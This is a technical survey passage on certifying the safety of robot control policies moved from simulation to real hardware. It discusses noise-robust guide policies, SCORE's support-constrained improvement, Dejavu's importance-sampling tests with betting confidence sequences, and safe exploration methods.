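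The proof sets $\delta$ to the distance from the source to the farthest possible target, so every target is among the systems on which the guide is already safe. The proof is correct, but to use it a designer needs the missing bound on the mismatch and a guide that is safe throughout the radius. The theorem does not give a value for $\delta$ or a formula for how much noise produces robustness over a given radius. Zubia and colleagues explain that such a formula exists only in special cases. If $\delta$ is large, there may be no safe guide.

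### Costs over 64 masses and frictions

Zubia and colleagues therefore measured robustness by experiment. A simulated robot had to avoid hazards in three environments. The first had one hazard, the second had five, and the third had eight hazards and eight movable vases. They ran each guide with 64 combinations of mass and friction, with both values ranging from 0.5 to 1.5 times those used in training. The table compares guides trained without disturbance to guides trained with action noise of $\alpha=0.29$.

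| Environment | Cost limit | Worst cost, no noise | Worst cost, noise 0.29 | Average cost, no noise | Average cost, noise 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard | 5 | 805.1 | 3.2 | 316.7 | 0.1 |
| Five hazards | 8 | 862.6 | 95.7 | 268.6 | 18.1 |
| Eight hazards and eight vases | 25 | 536.9 | 859.0 | 89.3 | 168.2 |

The noisy guide stays within the limit for every combination in the first environment. In the second, its worst cost is about a ninth of what it is without noise, but still twelve times the limit. In the third, it does worse than the guide without noise. Of the 45 guides in the paper's tables, only two meet the limit for all 64 combinations, both in the first environment, with noise of 0.23 and 0.29.

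Zubia and colleagues warn against using these costs to compare noise levels. The costs describe individual guides accurately, but they come from a single batch of training runs, so the differences between noise levels aren't statistically significant. In the first environment, the worst cost is 873.5 at a noise level of 0.12, 2.3 at 0.23 and 134.5 at 0.35. More noise doesn't steadily produce a safer guide, and another training run at 0.29 might not reproduce the 3.2. The data do establish that some guides are far more robust than others.

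The student trained on a difficult target, the five-hazard environment with 1.5 times the mass and half the friction. The robust guide had trained with noise of 0.29. In the first epoch, the safety cost with this guide was close to 100% lower than for a student learning from scratch, so training was almost completely safe from the start. The student also earned much more reward early on than one with a non-robust guide.

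That result doesn't extend to all targets. In the first environment, the guide with a worst cost of 3.2 reduced the first-epoch cost of students with random policies by only 19% on average compared with learning from scratch, and raised it by 195% for the worst combination of mass and friction. For students with deterministic policies, it reduced the cost by 86.5% on average and by 62.8% in the worst case.

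A guide that is safe on its own can still be bad at rescuing a student, because its own runs start in a safe place but it takes over from the student only after something has gone wrong. Zubia and colleagues point out that a policy that does nothing is often safe, but a student can't learn anything from it. Such a guide would also leave the robot in the hazard that the student drove into, incurring a cost at every step. The guide's worst-case cost on its own runs therefore can't replace a test of the guide and student together.

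### Training favours the simulator's mistakes

Training tends to exploit a simulator's errors partly because it searches through so many policies. Suppose a thousand policies each have a true safety cost of 1.3, which exceeds the budget of 1, and the simulator's cost estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each policy has only a 0.13% chance of appearing safe, but there is a 74% chance that at least one does, and training will select it.

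*The Open Ant* (2026), a paper about a low-cost legged robot, reports that a policy earned high rewards in simulation by rapidly jittering the robot's feet, which the physical robot couldn't reproduce. Simulators learned from data can be wrong in a more dangerous way. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined several simulators trained on 10,000 recorded moments of walking that included no falls. The simulators were accurate on new recordings of the same kind. But when policies trained in the simulators based on a single network, at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. The same policies fell in all 80 episodes when actual physics replaced the learned model. Comparing the simulators' predictions wouldn't necessarily have revealed the problem, because simulators that all fail to predict falls show little disagreement.

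Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) show in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* that the best policy in simulation can be impossible to carry out on the target. They call a policy realisable if some policy on the target could reach every state and action that the original policy visits in simulation. Their proof uses a system with five states, in which the shortest simulated route to the goal passes through a state where the real robot gets stuck. More optimisation makes the problem worse, because a better optimiser is more likely to find the impossible shortcut.

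Yu and colleagues studied the problem on a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand and eight tasks, such as picking up a credit card and screwing in a lightbulb. For each task, they started with a base policy trained on human demonstrations on the real robot, then improved it in simulation using several methods. FPO optimises the policy without restriction. RialTo penalises departures from demonstrated behaviour, and residual learning allows only small corrections to the base policy's actions. Their own method, SCORE, keeps the base policy fixed. The base policy turns random numbers into actions, and SCORE learns to choose those numbers, so it mostly selects among actions that the base policy could already produce. It then adds a small correction for precision.

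| Method | Average success in simulation | Average success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| FPO | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| RialTo | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Residual learning | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| SCORE | 76.2% | 89.9% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable because the simulated tasks had more varied and difficult starting conditions. The rankings are more informative. FPO was 60 percentage points better than the base policy in simulation and 20 points worse on the robot. In a ball-pushing task, it learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball using contact forces that exist only in the simulator. With the lightbulb, it twisted so hard that it pulled the stand off the table.

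*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) describes a similar restriction for a robotic fish. The fish's controller can produce only swimming motions of moderate size and frequency, close to those used to fit the simulator. The paper suggests that policies exploit whatever physics a simulator leaves out, but says its experiments don't prove this.

These restrictions exclude strange behaviour, where simulators are often least reliable, but they don't correct errors in the simulated outcome of ordinary behaviour. Any set of demonstrations for the small robot would probably include braking with 2 newtons, yet the simulator still underestimates the stopping distance by 28 mm. The designer still has to reserve those 28 mm to keep the braking robot off the wall. SCORE also needed 890 demonstrations on the real robot, so it isn't strictly zero-shot, and Yu and colleagues measured task success instead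 of a safety cost.

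## What can data from the target system establish before deployment?

A designer doesn't need to know how much two systems differ if recordings from the target can show that a new policy is safe there. For example, if a robot has braked cautiously on the real floor for a month, the designer can use the recordings to test a less cautious policy before installing it.

Simulated violation rates are a poor substitute for data from the target system. *MANIGUARD* (2026) tested twelve combinations of learned policy and setting on a Franka robot arm, with 30 runs of each in simulation and 30 on the physical arm. The correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for safety violations. Chance explains part of the low correlation for violations, since a 10% violation rate estimated from 30 runs has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

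### Testing one policy on another policy's runs

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, developed a test of this kind, called Dejavu. It bounds the safety cost of a candidate policy using only runs of a baseline policy that already operates safely on the target. The candidate is the proposed replacement for the baseline and can be trained in simulation by any method, such as SPiDR.

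Suppose the baseline on the real braking robot brakes 300 mm from the wall in 90% of runs and 270 mm from it in the other 10%. Early braking has a cost of 0 and late braking a cost of about 6.1, so the expected cost is 0.61, within the budget of 1. A candidate that brakes late in 20% of runs would have an expected cost of 1.22, which exceeds the budget. The simulated robot stops in time either way, so simulation does not reveal the problem, but the baseline's runs on the real robot do. The candidate is twice as likely to brake late, so each late run counts double, and the weighted average cost is $0.1\times2\times6.1=1.22$.

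Most policies make a choice at every step, so the ratios multiply. Writing $\pi$ for the baseline and $\pi'$ for the candidate, the weight after step $t$ is

$$R_t=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\pi'(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}.$$

A run's probability is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. Both policies face the same target, so the transition probabilities cancel in the ratio, and nobody needs to know them. The candidate's cost on the target is therefore an average over the baseline's runs there:

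$$C_{p^\star}(\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{p^\star,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^tR_tc_t\Big].$$

This method is called per-decision importance sampling. It doesn't use the simulator at all, so an inaccurate simulator can't bias the estimate.

Very large weights are a problem, because a few rare runs can then dominate the average. Dejavu caps each $R_t$ at a number $R_{\max}$ and stops the sum after $H$ steps:

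$$X=\sum_{t<H}\gamma^t\min(R_t,R_{\max})\,c_t.$$

If each step costs at most $c_{\max}$, then $X$ lies between 0 and $B=R_{\max}c_{\max}(1-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)$. Costs after step $H$ add at most $r=\gamma^Hc_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which the test includes.

Some reinforcement-learning algorithms cap each ratio separately, which is less safe than capping the product. If the robot's test capped each ratio at 1, late runs would no longer count double. The estimate would be 0.61, and the unsafe candidate would appear to meet the budget.

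### Betting that the cost is below the budget

The average of $X$ over finitely many runs can be too low by chance. Dejavu accounts for this with a betting confidence sequence, a method it takes from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. Imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets, before each run, that the weighted cost will be below the budget. With $Y_n=X_n/B$ for the scaled cost of the $n$-th run and $m=(d-r)/B$ for the scaled budget, the capital follows

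$$K_n=K_{n-1}\big(1+\lambda_n(m-Y_n)\big).$$

The stake $\lambda_n$ may depend on earlier runs but not on the current one. If the true average is at or above $m$, the bets don't make money on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the capital *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. At $\alpha=2.5\%$, growing the capital from 1 to 40 is strong evidence that the candidate meets its budget.

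Dejavu makes the candidate the new baseline when the capital reaches $1/\alpha$. (Tangri and Calliess state the equivalent rule that an upper confidence bound on the cost must be within the budget.) The inequality holds simultaneously for every number of runs, so the designer can check after each batch and stop as soon as the candidate passes. With an ordinary confidence interval, repeated checking would raise the error rate.

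### One failure allowance for unlimited tests

If every test had a 5% chance of promoting an unsafe candidate, the allowances for 20 tests would add up to 100%. Dejavu instead divides one lifetime allowance $\alpha$ into ever smaller releases:

$$\frac{\alpha}{1\times2},\quad\frac{\alpha}{2\times3},\quad\frac{\alpha}{3\times4},\ \dots$$

With a 5% allowance, the first three are 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and all of them together add up to exactly 5%.

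Each release covers all the tests against one baseline, and several candidates may fail before one is promoted. The very first test gets half of its release, 1.25%. If the candidate fails, the next test gets 0.63%, the one after that gets 0.21%, and so on.

If the test leads to promotion instead, its 1.25% carries over to the first test against the new baseline, raising that test's level to 1.81%. The 1.25% can be reused because, if the promoted policy is safe, the error it allowed for has not occurred. If the policy is unsafe, the lifetime guarantee has already failed, and later tests can't make it fail again. Over an unbroken series of promotions, the level rises towards 3.2% instead of shrinking to zero.

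After a refusal, the designer can reuse the baseline's runs to test the next candidate, provided that neither those runs nor the refusal influenced it. The guarantee is lost if the designer corrects the simulator with the recordings that exposed a bad candidate and then tests the improved candidate on the same recordings. After a promotion, the test needs new runs because the baseline has changed.

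### Three tasks with deliberately wrong simulators

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, all in simulation. A second simulator with altered physics took the place of the real system.

| Task | Safety cost of 1 for | How the target differs from the simulator | Budget | Average target steps used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | Each step above 3.21 m/s | 10–30% more actuator gain, up to 10% less mass, up to 20% less damping | 5 | 9.57 million |
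| PointGoal | Each step in a hazard | 10–30% more actuator gain, 10–35% less damping, slightly different mass, a one-step delay | 8 | 8.65 million |
| IcyLake | Each visit to an icy tile | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% | 1.4 | 0.80 million |

The experiments included 20 runs of every method on each task. Dejavu had a lifetime allowance of 7.5%, plus 2.5% for the chance that the first baseline was unsafe, and the share of runs with an unsafe policy stayed within the combined 10%. Twenty runs are too few to confirm such a rate precisely, since even 20 runs without a violation would be compatible with a true rate of almost 14%.

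An older test, high-confidence policy improvement, was also safe but hardly improved its policies. It allowed a 7.5% chance of error in each test, so the total allowance would exceed 100% after 14 tests. Constrained policy optimisation, which learned directly on the target system, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the budget.

SPiDR also stayed safe but earned less reward than Dejavu. It trained without target data, but Tangri and Calliess used trials on the target to choose its penalty weight. Dejavu needed no such tuning, though its tests used millions of steps on the target.

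### How many runs a test needs

The cap in the experiments was $R_{\max}=e\approx2.72$. On HalfCheetahVelocity, with runs of 1,000 steps and $\gamma=0.99$, this gives $B\approx272$, more than 50 times the budget. A run with no safety cost can therefore increase the gambler's capital by at most 0.94%. The first test had a level of 1.875%, so the capital had to reach 53. By this calculation, even a candidate with no safety cost needs at least 427 runs. The minimum is 265 runs for PointGoal and 974 for IcyLake.

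(The IcyLake figure leaves out the allowance $r$ for later costs. The published formula gives $r=36.6$ there, so no candidate could meet a budget of 1.4. The experiments must have left it out too, which is legitimate if the task ends after 100 steps.)

Candidates closer to the budget need more data. Tangri and Calliess call the gap between the budget and the average of $X+r$ the slack $s$, and prove that the expected number of runs is at least

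$$2\ln\frac1{\alpha}\times\frac{B-d+r}{s}.$$

When the weighted costs vary a lot between runs, the number grows with $1/s^2$ instead. To avoid wasting runs, Dejavu rejects a candidate early if it is unlikely to pass within the data limit.

The simulator's accuracy affects how many runs are needed because it changes the slack. If an accurate simulator proposes a HalfCheetahVelocity candidate with a simulated cost of 2.5, the candidate has a slack of about 2.5 and needs at least 849 runs on average. If a second simulator proposes a candidate with the same simulated cost but underestimates the cost by 1.5, the candidate's true cost is 4, so its slack is only about 1 and it needs at least 2,122 runs on average. If the simulator underestimates the cost by more than 2.5, the candidate is unsafe and more data won't help it pass. These figures are calculated from the formula, because Tangri and Calliess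 didn't vary the simulator's accuracy in their experiments.

They also use the total variation form of the simulation lemma to bound the slack from below. The lemma's error term can easily exceed the whole budget, but here that only prevents the designer from predicting how much data the test will need.

The 9.57 million steps on HalfCheetahVelocity correspond to 9,570 runs. At 50 decisions a second, the rate of the humanoid in Mestres and colleagues' work, they would take just over two days of continuous operation. That may be acceptable for a fleet of delivery robots already in service, but not for a prototype that needs an engineer beside it.

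All these figures concern expected cost. The same approach can bound the probability of a violation by assigning an undiscounted cost of 1 to the first violation in each run. Showing that this probability is at most 1%, at the same level and with the same cap, takes at least 2,156 runs without a violation. No finite number of runs can establish a hard guarantee.

### When two policies overlap too little

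The proof requires that $R_t$ never exceed $R_{\max}$. This condition is hard to meet because small differences between two policies multiply over the steps of a run. If the candidate is 1.1 times as likely as the baseline to take the action chosen at each step, the weight after 50 steps is about 117. Raising the cap to 117 would allow that weight, but the first test on HalfCheetahVelocity would then need almost 19,000 runs, even for a candidate with no safety cost.

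The test works only when the candidate policy is close to the baseline. Suppose both policies draw one motor command at each step from normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the candidate's mean is always higher by a tenth of that standard deviation. With the cap at 2.72, the average weight after 1,000 steps is about 0.18, compared with 1 without a cap, so the test misses most of what the candidate would do late in the run. If the means differ by only a hundredth of the standard deviation, the cap has almost no effect. Dejavu therefore penalises candidates during training for differing from the baseline, and reaches larger changes through repeated promotions.

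Runs from a deterministic baseline can't be used to evaluate a candidate that chooses other actions, because they never contain those actions. The designer also has to know how likely the baseline was to choose each recorded action, which may be impossible if the baseline is a human operator.

Overlap also determines whether the recordings contain the relevant failures. If the weights never exceed 2.72, any event within the horizon is at most 2.72 times as likely under the candidate as under the baseline. A candidate that often falls therefore can't overlap this well with a baseline that never does. Training in a simulator tends to produce policies whose weights exceed this limit. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, the policies that fell had imagined states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times farther from the recorded data than those of the reference policy.

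The overlap assumption didn't hold exactly in Dejavu's experiments. After capping, the average weight was 0.80 on HalfCheetahVelocity, 0.92 on PointGoal and 0.98 on IcyLake, instead of 1. The missing weight can make the test underestimate the cost. If each average were the same at every step, the underestimate could be up to 20, 8 and 1.3 by the formula of Tangri and Calliess, against budgets of 5, 8 and 1.4. The actual underestimate may be far smaller, because the cap removes more weight late in a run, when discounting makes costs matter less.

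The theorem therefore doesn't strictly guarantee safety in these experiments. The main evidence for safety comes from Tangri and Calliess's separate evaluation of each deployed policy on the target. A designer could avoid relying on the assumption by adding the largest possible hidden cost to every run's result, but with averages like these, few candidates would pass.

### Where the first safe policy comes from

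Dejavu also needs a first baseline policy, which must run on the target before any target data exist. For the two robot tasks, Tangri and Calliess trained this policy in simulation with a lower budget, 0.5 instead of 5 on HalfCheetahVelocity and 1 instead of 8 on PointGoal. They chose these budgets using trial runs under the most adverse target settings. They then certified the policy using 256 of its runs on the target, the first of which would be a zero-shot transfer on a real robot.

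Dejavu assumes that runs are independent and share the same distribution of starting states and the same dynamics, so the target must not change between the baseline's runs and the candidate's. If the baseline's runs were recorded in a dry summer, the test gives no guarantee for a candidate that drives on wet floors in autumn. Tangri and Calliess name systems that change over time, or that run continuously without resets, as future work.

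### Letting the new policy run

If failures during testing are tolerable, for instance because the wall is padded, the designer can measure the new policy directly, which removes the overlap requirement. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) also uses a betting argument here, but sets the stakes using simulators. Each simulator in a large collection predicts the mean and variance of the real results. The method gives more weight to simulators that have predicted well so far and uses their combined prediction to bet on the next trial.

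Only real results change the gambler's capital, so the interval for the true average is valid however bad the simulators are, though bad simulators make it wider. In tests on synthetic data and real robots, the intervals were about 52% narrower on average than those of other methods, and about 32% narrower with at most 30 trials.

*SafeAPT* (2022), by Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, first builds a repertoire of diverse policies in simulation and stores each one's simulated trajectory and safety score. Two Gaussian-process models then predict the safety and reward of every policy in the repertoire on the real robot. The method runs the policy with the best combined score, updates both models with the result and chooses again. A few trials can thus provide information about many policies. But the first policy is chosen without any real data, so the first trial can be dangerous if the simulator is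 wrong about safety.

Engineers can reduce this risk with an intermediate stage. Sim-to-Lab-to-Real, by Hsu and colleagues, trains one policy for the task and a second for safety, which overrides dangerous actions. Training moves from the simulator to a more realistic "lab" environment before deployment. The method then gives a statistical upper bound on the policies' average failure rate in new environments. The bound holds only if those environments come from the same distribution as the ones in the lab, so it wouldn't cover a building with sloping floors if the lab had only level ones.

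*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* verifies policies in simulation and runs only the verified ones on a real cartpole and quadrotor. It proposes judging a policy's readiness by the size of the region in which the policy is safe in simulation. A policy with a large safe region may tolerate more error, but the region is measured on the source system, so its size can't replace a test on the target.

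### Learning on the target without a known safe candidate

Safe exploration methods update the policy while it runs. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from existing policies, which can come from a simulator. Its algorithm, SOOPER, uses them both to stay safe and to find promising regions to explore. The guide in Zubia and colleagues' work plays a similar protective role. In both cases, the protection is only as good as the prior policy's behaviour on the target system.

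*SLowRL* (2026) fine-tunes walking and jumping policies on a real robot, with a separate recovery policy to prevent damage. It updates each network layer by a rank-one matrix, so a layer of 256 by 256 weights requires learning 512 numbers instead of 65,536. These updates were enough to adapt a jumping policy to the robot. They also help preserve the safe behaviour learned in simulation, although a small change in weights can still cause a large change in cost.

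Exploration has to leave familiar states to learn anything new. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) therefore steers the policy towards a chosen level of uncertainty, high enough to provide new data but low enough that the simulator's errors don't cause unrecoverable failures. Finding that level requires knowing how uncertainty relates to the actual mismatch between the simulator and the target system, so the mismatch still has to be bounded.

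*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) requires a barrier function that is valid for the unknown system with some margin, but no safe baseline or initial model of the dynamics. The method learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process, and a filter accepts only inputs that keep the barrier condition true even in the worst case consistent with the model. When no input passes, the controller tries the one that *might* raise the barrier value most, measures the result and updates the model.

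This works if the controller learns faster than the robot approaches the boundary. If a robot can move at 1 m/s, is 100 mm from the boundary and may need 100 measurements to find a safe input, it must take a measurement at least once every millisecond. (The published theorem reverses the inequality and requires a *minimum* time between measurements, although according to the accompanying text they must be frequent.) Capone and colleagues tested the method in simulations of cruise control and a quadcopter. Besides the barrier, the guarantee requires known limits on the system's speed and on the roughness of its dynamics, so it relies on other prior knowledge instead of a mismatch bound.

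### Which tests are available for a given robot

A braking robot that has never run on the real floor has no safe baseline. If it must never hit the wall, its designer needs a bound on the mismatch or prior knowledge that can replace it, such as a valid barrier function and limits on the dynamics. If the wall is soft enough that collisions are acceptable, the designer can instead run the policy and measure its cost.

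Once a cautious version is running safely, a designer can use its data to test faster versions without any mismatch bound, provided that the cautious version varies its braking at random and records the probabilities. The designer can therefore give the first policy a large safety margin and reduce it as faster versions are promoted. However, random variation means that the cautious version must sometimes brake later than it otherwise would, and those runs count towards its own safety budget.
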